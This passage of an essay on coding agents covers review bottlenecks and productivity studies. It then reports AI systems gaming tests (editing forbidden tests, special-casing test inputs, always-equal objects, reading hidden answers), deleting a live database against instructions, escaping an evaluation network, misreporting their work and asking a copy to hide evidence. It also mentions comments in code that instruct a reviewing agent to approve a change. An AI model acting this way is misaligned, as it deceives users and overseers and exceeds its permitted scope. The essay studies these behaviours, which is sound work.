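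The amount of code limits how closely people can read it. Business Standard reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's engineers each contributed, on average, more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Developers at large organizations have traditionally spent 10% to 15% of their working hours reviewing code. If an engineer spent 10% of the week on review in 2024 and now had to read 45 times as much at the same pace, reviewing one week's code would take four and a half working weeks. Some of the new code may be of a kind that nobody needs to read closely, such as files that a program generates or a mechanical translation between languages. But engineers must have stopped reading most of their code line by line at the old pace, as the Scion engineers have.

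### More code without more finished work

The best evidence about employers that aren't AI companies comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026). The two Harvard economists used Jellyfish's records of about 300 million work events at 718 firms, from January 2021 to March 2026. The records show when somebody saved a change to the code, opened a pull request, commented on one or finished a task.

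Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design. Suppose one firm adopts coding agents in March and a similar firm adopts them in September. Between those months, the later firm's output shows roughly how the earlier firm's would have changed without agents. If code output rises by 35% at the first firm and by 5% at the second, the estimated effect of the agents is 30 percentage points. The estimate is sound only if output at the two firms would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption often depended on how long security checks, legal approval and trials took, which has little to do with a firm's growth. If firms that were about to expand hurried their approvals through, the estimates would be too high.

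| Outcome after a firm adopts | Code-completing assistants | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Finished tasks and projects | No significant rise | No significant rise |

(Of the three code figures for assistants, only the one for commits is statistically significant.)

Chen and Stratton can rule out an increase of more than 12% in finished work from agents. Firms might have been finishing larger tasks rather than more of them, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer. They found no change in the average predicted time. Review delayed the extra code. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

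Up to March 2026, reviewers at ordinary firms seem to have read agents' code and found more to object to. They wrote more comments, which they wouldn't have done if they had stopped supervising. However, Chen and Stratton's data end before last summer's models, and an average over 718 firms can hide some where nobody reads the agents' code.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), AI raised coding activity in their data by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

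Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 open-source repositories before and after agents arrived there, along with 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so the change is not clear evidence that agents made reviewers complacent. The developers who worked alongside agents differed mainly in writing pull request descriptions that were 77% longer and in testing somewhat more.

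The comparison suggests that agents did not cause the laxer reviewing that a simple before-and-after study would have attributed to them. But it may have missed a wider effect of AI, because reviewers in repositories without visible agent activity can still paste changes into a chatbot and ask whether they look all right. If AI had made reviewing laxer everywhere, the comparison group would have changed too, and the method would have found no effect.

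In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) tallied the outcomes of agents' pull requests. They collected 220,612 closed pull requests from 489 popular Python repositories, up to November 2025, and identified 9,428 as agents' work from traces such as the branch name or a line crediting Claude as co-author.

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged |
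|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6,057 | 90% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 76% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1,259 | 69% |
| Cursor | 541 | 54% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 38% |

Overall, people still turned down more than a fifth of the agents' pull requests. Users will have a high merge rate whether they check an agent's work in private and submit only the good part, or merge their own agent's changes unread. The data don't distinguish between the two, so the table should not be read as a ranking of the agents or as evidence that people trusted Codex blindly.

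Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also compared how often 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and 2,275 by people had introduced a fault. The agents' changes did as well or slightly better, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. This is reassuring about the changes people accepted, but agents mostly got repetitive, well-defined tasks, and we can't tell how they would have done if people hadn't rejected their other changes.

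People still cite METR's 2025 trial in these arguments, though it tested tools from early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks, and were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, though they believed afterwards that it had made them faster. When METR repeated the trial with newer tools, returning developers appeared to be about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, but the margins of error included no effect. METR doubted even these figures, because many developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

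That reluctance is more relevant to supervision than the speeds are. A programmer who won't work without an agent depends on it, though he may still read every line it writes. The first trial is also a reason not to rely on what developers say about their own habits. If they can misjudge whether they are working faster, they can probably misjudge how carefully they are reading the agent's code.

### A queue for reviewers

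Extra code can fail to become extra software when reviewers can't keep up. Suppose a team's reviewers can handle 50 changes a week and its programmers submit 40. The team then adopts coding agents, and submissions rise by 30% to 52. Two changes are now left over every week, so after a year 104 are waiting, and a new one has to wait about two weeks. The team still can't merge more than 50 changes a week, so later improvements in the agents only lengthen the queue.

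The trouble starts before the limit. Changes don't arrive evenly, and some take much longer to review than others. In the simplest standard model of such a queue, the average time from submission to decision is

T = 1 / (m − s) weeks

where m is the number of changes the reviewers can handle in a week and s is the number submitted.

| Submitted per week | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
| 40 | Half a working day |
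| 45 | One working day |
| 49 | One week |
| 52 | Grows without limit |

Chen and Stratton's 23% rise in pull requests would take this team from 40 a week to about 49. The team could still review them all, but the average wait would be ten times as long. If the agents' changes also took 10% longer to review, the team could handle only about 45 a week, and the queue would keep growing.

A team can stop supervising without anyone deciding to. Suppose its reviewers have 40 hours a week between them and spend 48 minutes on each change, so they can review 50 a week. If 52 come in each week, a queue builds up. The team could hire more reviewers or have its programmers submit less, but it is easier to spend 46 minutes on each change. Nobody would notice the missing two minutes, and the queue would be gone. If submissions then doubled, each change would get 23 minutes, and at 500 a week it would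 get less than five.

The length of the review queue is, by itself, a poor guide to how closely people supervise the agents. A long queue is annoying but shows that people are still reading, while a short one may mean either that reviewers are efficient or that they have given up reading. The firms in Chen and Stratton's data had mostly put up with longer reviews, but it is unclear how long they will continue to.

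### The case for ending human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that human review is now redundant for most code changes and that agents should take it over. He relies entirely on other people's data.

He starts from four purposes of code review: finding faults, keeping the style consistent, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of what is changing. He points out that people were never very good at finding faults, and earlier research at Microsoft found that reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements. An agent can consider the whole file, its history and the test suite together, run the tests and fix what it finds at any hour. It can also write explanations and summaries for the team.

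Monperrus especially criticizes the arrangement most companies have chosen, in which an agent writes the code and a person must approve it. The code looks plausible, the tests pass, and a real check would take a long time, so the person approves, and the company gets the delay of a review without the protection. He would instead have a separate agent review each change and call in a person only when that agent is unsure or the change is risky. He would keep human approval for new architecture, high-risk changes, and regulated software where a named person has to answer for the result. These exceptions would presumably cover the clinic's patient records but not the translator's expense tracker.

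Chen and Stratton found the predicted bottleneck. But the claim that review of agents' code is an empty formality has not held up. Reviewers at those 718 firms wrote more comments and asked for more revisions, which they wouldn't have done if they were approving whatever looked plausible.

Monperrus also relies heavily on the SWE-bench benchmark, where agents solve over 80% of the tasks. METR showed maintainers patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of them, often for reasons that no test covers. That supports some kind of review, though not necessarily by people.

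Anthropic examined the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website and found that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of them, according to The Decoder. All of those bugs had passed the company's checks at the time, so the finding shows only that adding an agent to those checks would have been a real gain. To justify removing human reviewers, a company would also need to know how many of the bugs they catch an agent would miss. Past incidents can't show this, because bugs that reviewers catch are fixed before they cause one.

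The hardest objection is that the writer and the reviewer may overlook the same faults. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of faults. If two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of the faults get past both of them. If they miss exactly the same faults, 40% get past, and adding more reviewers like them would not help. An agent that thinks nine o'clock on a Monday is an adequate test for double bookings may well accept the same test from another copy of itself. Monperrus acknowledges the danger and proposes several reviewing agents built on different models, which must agree before a change goes in. This should help, but models from different companies have learned from much the same public code. His argument depends on how much their mistakes overlap, which researchers can measure.

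He also admits that somebody could hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code, such as a comment telling it to approve the change, and that nobody has a complete defense against this. Such a comment would more likely alarm a human reviewer than persuade them.

Ending routine review might also worsen the decisions people still make. Some employees at Anthropic worry that they are losing the deeper skills needed to write and critique code, because it is hard to take the time to learn something when output comes so easily. Monperrus expects developers to become people who specify the work and step in when the stakes are high, but a developer who hasn't read much code for two years may not be much help in those cases.

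### Finding out whether anyone is reading

People who regard coding agents as tools can point out that human attention limits the work at the company where agents write nearly all the code. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that more and more human work would consist of controlling AI, and the growth in sessions spent directing and monitoring agents fits that prediction. The other side can answer that people now exercise very little of this control. Users leave about 80% of the execution decisions to the model, and at Anthropic there is too much code to read most of it closely. A manager also controls her staff by setting targets and looking at results, but that doesn't make them her tools.

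I would give more weight here to the view that agency is a matter of degree, at least as a description of how people work. The same product produced both the 45-second turn and the 94-minute one, and within a week a single user may go from approving each command to watching, and then to going to bed while it runs. In Feng and colleagues' terms, she moves from approver to observer with the same product. But the queue shows that the degree depends on users and deadlines as well as design, and a rise in submissions can lower it even when no setting changes.

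The figures so far on approvals, interruptions, merge rates and review times are only indirect measures of what is in dispute, which is whether a person would notice if the agent got something wrong. A company could measure this directly by slipping known faults into a random sample of its agents' changes, with the reviewers' general consent, and counting how many they caught before the merge. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by showing them images of weapons that aren't in the bag. The company would have to remove the faults reviewers missed before they reached customers. The count would give the share of faults that people catch across all changes, including those nobody reads.

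A single figure for the share of planted faults that reviewers catch would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows what share they caught when people wrote all the code. The company would also need to plant faults in changes written by people, and to repeat the test as the number of submissions grows. If reviewers kept catching about as many as before, that would support the tool view's claim that people are still in control better than any usage statistic can. If they caught hardly any but kept approving changes, that control would be only formal. The company could also test reviewing agents on the same faults to see whether Monperrus is right that they can replace people.

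## Whose aim the system follows when tests and intentions part

Most faults that a reviewer finds in an agent's code are plain mistakes, but sometimes the fault is what got the code through the tests. Views differ most about what happened in these cases. When a tool goes wrong, it falls short of its user's purpose. A blunt saw cuts badly, but it has no other aim. An agent can also succeed at something nobody asked for, like an estate agent who sells a client's house cheaply to a friend. If coding agents do that, it is harder for defenders of the tool view to say that the translator's purpose was the only one in the overnight run.

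### How a failing test comes to pass

Suppose step 7 of that run had gone differently. The test requires April's spending to come to 60.00, and the import has just failed on the payment of 13 April. The model makes the import skip any line it can't read, instead of making it read dates with the day first, and rewrites the test to check only that the import finishes. In the morning the translator reads, correctly, that all the tests pass, but her tracker lists the groceries under March and leaves out the train fare.

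The model could also have left the test alone and written an import that returns 60.00 whenever the file is called april.csv. The tracker would then work for the test file but not for May's.

Training on test results can reward both tricks. In the earlier example, two of eight attempts passed and each earned +0.75. If one of them had passed by loosening the test, training would have reinforced the loosening as much as the real repair. Developers therefore usually score attempts with hidden tests that the model can't edit, but a model can still pass these without working out the fix itself. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes a common way this happens. Many training tasks, like those in SWE-bench, start from an old version of a public project. If developers forget to remove the later history, the real fix is still in the repository, and a model that finds and copies it earns the full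 reward.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Counting how often agents game tests is hard because someone has to read each run and decide whether the pass was honest. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem by making honest passes impossible. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 short programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the specification.

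In the "one-off" version, a single expected value is wrong, as if the translator's test required 61.00. In the "conflicting" version, the test requires two incompatible results, such as both 60.00 and 61.00 from the same file. The agents could read and edit the tests, but their instructions were to put the specification first, leave the tests unchanged, and stop and explain if a test looked wrong. So any pass counts as gaming, and the ideal score is zero.

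GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. It passed 54% of the conflicting ones, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for o3. GPT-5 cheated much less on the short problems, passing only 2.9% of the one-off versions.

The Claude models mostly edited the tests, which their instructions explicitly forbade. GPT-5 and o3 used more varied methods. Some of their programs detected the test and returned a special answer, some counted the test's calls and returned a different answer the second time, and some returned an object that would compare as equal to anything.

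A programmer might defend some of the one-off passes, because in real projects the tests are often more up to date than the written description, and following them can be sensible. But no user could want an object that equals everything, so the defense doesn't cover that case.

Zhong and colleagues then varied the instructions and the models' access to the tests. On the conflicting short problems, stricter instructions cut the rate at which GPT-5 gamed the tests from 92% to 1%, and o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. Stricter instructions made less difference on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Making the tests read-only stopped the models from editing them, which helped a lot with Opus 4.1, but the models could still game the tests in other ways. Hiding the tests brought passes on the conflicting tasks close to zero, but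 it also worsened results on the ordinary versions.

The most useful change was letting agents submit a flag that asked for a person and ended the run. In the main experiment, the instructions told the agent to stop at a flawed test, but the harness made it continue for a fixed number of turns and kept sending back failures. With the flag available, GPT-5's rate of gaming the tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Opus 4.1's changed much less. A good part of the gaming by OpenAI's models therefore came from a set-up that gave them no acceptable way to fail.

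### Warnings and the models of 2026

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) reports that four newer models gamed between 78% and 100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench. This needn't mean that models have got worse, since a change in prompt wording alone once cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%.

Their own experiment shows the effect of wording more clearly. They added an "admin" folder containing the reference solution and the scorer's tests to each of 89 command-line tasks, and a monitor recorded any access to it. Each model attempted every task under five different instructions. The table gives the share of runs in which each model opened the planted files.

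| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid unintended ways of solving the task | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| The same, with a hint that information may leak | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Don't open solutions or tests; solve the task yourself | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
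| Don't read the contents of "admin" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

The top row is weak evidence of bad intent. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid opening them, and a person who finds a reference solution in the project may well think it is there to help. In one such run, Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them.

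The second row is more troubling. It is also the closest to ordinary use, because users can ask an agent not to cheat but can't list every shortcut in advance. Four of the models still opened the files in roughly one-eighth to one-quarter of runs. GLM-5.2 also found a gap in the narrowest ban, reasoning in one run that the instruction prohibited reading the files but not running them.

### Looking up the answer

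An agent doesn't need to change the tests if it can find somebody else's solution. When Scale Labs changed its test-writing tasks in July 2026, it reported that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had searched for the projects' real fixes online and in the repository's history. When the history didn't help, they had sometimes turned to source files from installed packages.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026), from the same company, later measured how common this was by having language models examine 3,810 passing runs. It counted a violation only if the record showed how the agent had got round the task, that it had done so knowingly, and that this affected the score. On SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It then fell to 11% for Fable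 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

Luo and colleagues decline to attribute the drop to better alignment, meaning a closer match between what the models do and what people want. The runs came from different set-ups, and a model that can't reach the history or the network can't look anything up. The newest models also passed fewer of the tasks that had an opening. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those 13. But this explains only a little of the drop, because the violation rate still fell from 67% to 11% on the 36 tasks that both models passed.

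Looking up a fix may not belong in the same category as loosening tests. If the clinic's agent found that another project had already fixed the same double-booking bug and copied the fix, the clinic would be happy, as long as the license allowed it. Lookup defeats the purpose of the people who run a benchmark, because they want to know whether the model can work out the fix. But it often serves the purpose stated in the task, which is to get the bug fixed. A looked-up fix is therefore much weaker evidence that a system has stopped following its user's aim than an import that recognizes april.csv.

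In an experiment published in November 2026, Gui went further and left no answers for the models to find. Several current models worked on 20 hard tasks from three large projects, including Linux, with no network access and no later repository history. They could read the code but not change it. Nearly every model looked for the answer anyway. The models usually began with an honest attempt and, when it stalled, searched the repository's history, then its internal storage, and sometimes the rest of the disk.

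Gui calls this a "learned shortcut" picked up from training tasks that leaked their answers, not a sign of intelligence. The explanation is plausible but untested, since Gui didn't compare models trained with and without leaks. Some of the counted actions may also have been innocent. One of the 20 tasks involved a faulty package dependency, and listing the installed packages is a natural first step in fixing one.

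### One model with three time horizons

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run in the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The model's resulting time horizon depends almost entirely on how those runs are scored.

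| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three figures a sound measurement. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so it isn't a neutral compromise.

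The rows differ by a factor of about 24 because the top row measures how long a task the model can do in the way its examiners intended, while the bottom row measures how long a task it can get the scorer to accept. For a tool, the two would be nearly the same, since a tool such as a saw has no way to get work accepted without doing it.

METR adds that task wording can affect how often a model cheats. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

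### Beyond the task

Agents have ignored explicit instructions as well as tests. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was building an application with Replit's coding agent, reported that it had deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent also told him, wrongly, that the data couldn't be restored.

A far larger incident occurred in July 2026, when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation got out of their closed network and into the systems of Hugging Face, whose researchers had argued in 2025 against building fully autonomous agents. s2pmag's *OpenAI abandonne GPT-6.1 Astra* lists it with other cases in which OpenAI's agents left their test environments or used outside services in ways nobody had approved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August,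 found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to get the answers.

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain also faulted how the model reported on its own work. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) links the scope problem to intended strengths, since OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and not to give up at an obstacle. In testing, it tried to use a service it had no permission for.

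OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had also paused training of its most capable models and resumed it only after cutting off their internet access. This restriction limits what the models can reach, but they may still look for ways round an obstacle. Outside testers could examine whether they do.

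Nobody has named anything that Replit's agent gained by deleting a database, not even a passed test, so the deletion looks more like a dangerous malfunction than the pursuit of a rival aim. By contrast, the agents' actions at Hugging Face served the aim of doing well in the evaluation.

### Three explanations

People explain this behavior in three ways. One is that the system has acquired an aim of its own, such as making the tests pass. Another is that training optimized it for a badly specified measure and left it with habits that used to score well. The third is that the instruction was ambiguous and the system guessed wrong. These explanations lead to different predictions about how the system will behave when conditions change.

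| Explanation | Somebody forbids the shortcut | The system can't see the tests | The task changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aim of its own | It finds a way that the ban doesn't cover, or hides what it did | It searches for the tests or the answer | It goes after a pass wherever one is available, by whatever means suit |
| A badly specified measure | The habit weakens as far as training also rewarded obedience | It searches if searching paid off in training | The habit appears in tasks like those in training, and not in others |
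| An ambiguous instruction | The gaming stops | It follows the specification as best it can | Gaming appears wherever the wording leaves a doubt |

Explicit bans are very effective, which supports the view that models act against their users' intentions because their instructions are ambiguous. In the experiment by Roth and colleagues, three of the five models stopped or nearly stopped opening the planted files once the instruction described them. But ambiguity can't explain every case. On ImpossibleBench, the Claude models edited tests they had been clearly told not to edit, and Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the forbidden folder in one run out of six. METR also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol once tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of its misbehavior, which a system that had merely misunderstood its instructions would have no reason to do.

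Results from hidden tests are weaker evidence of an agent's aim than they seem. Passes on ImpossibleBench fell almost to zero when the tests were hidden, but an agent can't match a wrong value it has never seen, whatever its aim. The searches that Gui recorded are evidence against ambiguity as the explanation, because the agents had a clear task and looked for its answer elsewhere. They don't show whether the agents were pursuing an aim or following a habit. Gui takes the futility of the searches as a sign of habit, but an agent that was trying to find the answer could also search in places that turn out not to contain it.

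The best evidence against a single, steady aim of passing tests is that models game them more on some tasks than on others. Among the four models that Roth and colleagues ran on several benchmarks, GLM-5.2 gamed most often on their own benchmark and least often on ImpossibleBench. On EvilGenie, none of the four gamed more than 2% of the tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested models on 21 text games, likewise found that a model's record in one setting doesn't predict its behavior in another. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 never gamed a task, and the worst model gamed 13.9% of the time.

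Some of this variation only reflects opportunity. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) had agents try to raise a model's score on various tests. Its automatic check flagged most runs for gaming on one test of function calls, but no agent gamed a set of mathematics problems. Where a test could be gamed, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 nearly always wrote training examples to match the questions the model had got wrong. The GPT models seldom did that. They mostly reran the same training with different random starting points and kept the best score. If the models were all guided only by the score, they would probably converge on whatever method worked best. Their persistent differences look more like a result of different training.

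Task difficulty doesn't fully explain why agents game tests either. Gui, like Roth and colleagues, found more gaming on harder tasks, as one would expect if agents resort to it when honest work gets too hard. But in the runs Roth and colleagues examined, half of the first instances of gaming came in the first quarter of the run, which is early if gaming is a last resort. On ImpossibleBench, agents gamed tasks most when the original versions were easy, perhaps because an agent has to understand the code to fool its tests.

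On present evidence, badly specified measures explain more of the cases where tests and intentions diverge than anything else does, and ambiguity explains a good share of the rest. But a badly specified measure doesn't rule out an acquired aim, since training on one may be how a system acquires an aim its developers never intended. It matters whether training produced a fixed routine or something that finds new means when the old ones fail.

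There is some evidence that agents find another route when one is blocked. In one of the repairs by Luo and colleagues, the researchers blocked the route to a withheld test but left a second copy elsewhere, and the agent found and read it in one of seven later attempts. In another task, three models had all copied a published description of a robot. When the researchers cut the network, Fable 5 worked the answer out properly in one attempt out of three, and the rest failed. This looks like a system that takes the easiest route to a finished task, which is sometimes the honest one, rather than one with a fixed preference for cheating.

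### Turning the tests off

Defenders of the tool view can say that other software does this too. A route planner that minimizes distance may send a lorry under a low bridge, and people blame the measure rather than suspecting the planner of malice. The comparison fails in one respect, because the planner is minimizing distance when it chooses the route, whereas the model received no rewards while it worked overnight on the translator's computer. The measure was applied months earlier, in training, and if the model loosens her test now, it does so because of something it retained from that training.

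This gives people who consider the systems agents a basis for their argument. In terms of Anscombe's shopping list, a run that passes the loosened test but misfiles the user's groceries seems to succeed by the system's own list and fail by the user's. They have to accept, though, that the contents of the system's list seem to vary with the task and the model, and that a sentence in the instructions often removes them.

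That supports the view that designers set the degree of agency, since wording, read-only files and a way to give up all changed the rates, some of them greatly. But the most effective measures named a specific shortcut, and designers can name only the shortcuts they have thought of. GPT-6.1 Astra is a difficult case for this view, because OpenAI set out to make a more persistent model and got one that kept pursuing tasks beyond what it was permitted to do.

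A fairly easy experiment would show whether an agent games tests because it aims to pass them or out of habit. Researchers would give the agent the expense tracker with a test that contradicts the translator's request. In half of the runs, they would tell it, truthfully, that nobody will ever run the test and that only she will judge the result. An agent that aims to pass would have no reason to change the test in those runs, while one acting out of habit should loosen it about as often as in the others. If the gaming stops, further runs in which the test counts but the instructions plainly forbid gaming it would show whether unclear wording was the only problem.

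Developers could test Gui's explanation by training two copies of one model, the first on tasks that leak their answers and the second on tasks that don't, and then giving both the same sealed problems. If only the first copy searched for answers, the behavior would have come from careless training data, which would support the view that the agent is a badly made tool. If both searched, there would be a much stronger case that the agent is pursuing an aim.

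Models may recognize that such an experiment is a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment and warns that a future model with a cleaner record might only have learned to avoid detection. So the runs should be ordinary jobs for real users who have agreed to take part, and researchers should judge them from the logged commands and the finished code, not from the agent's summary.
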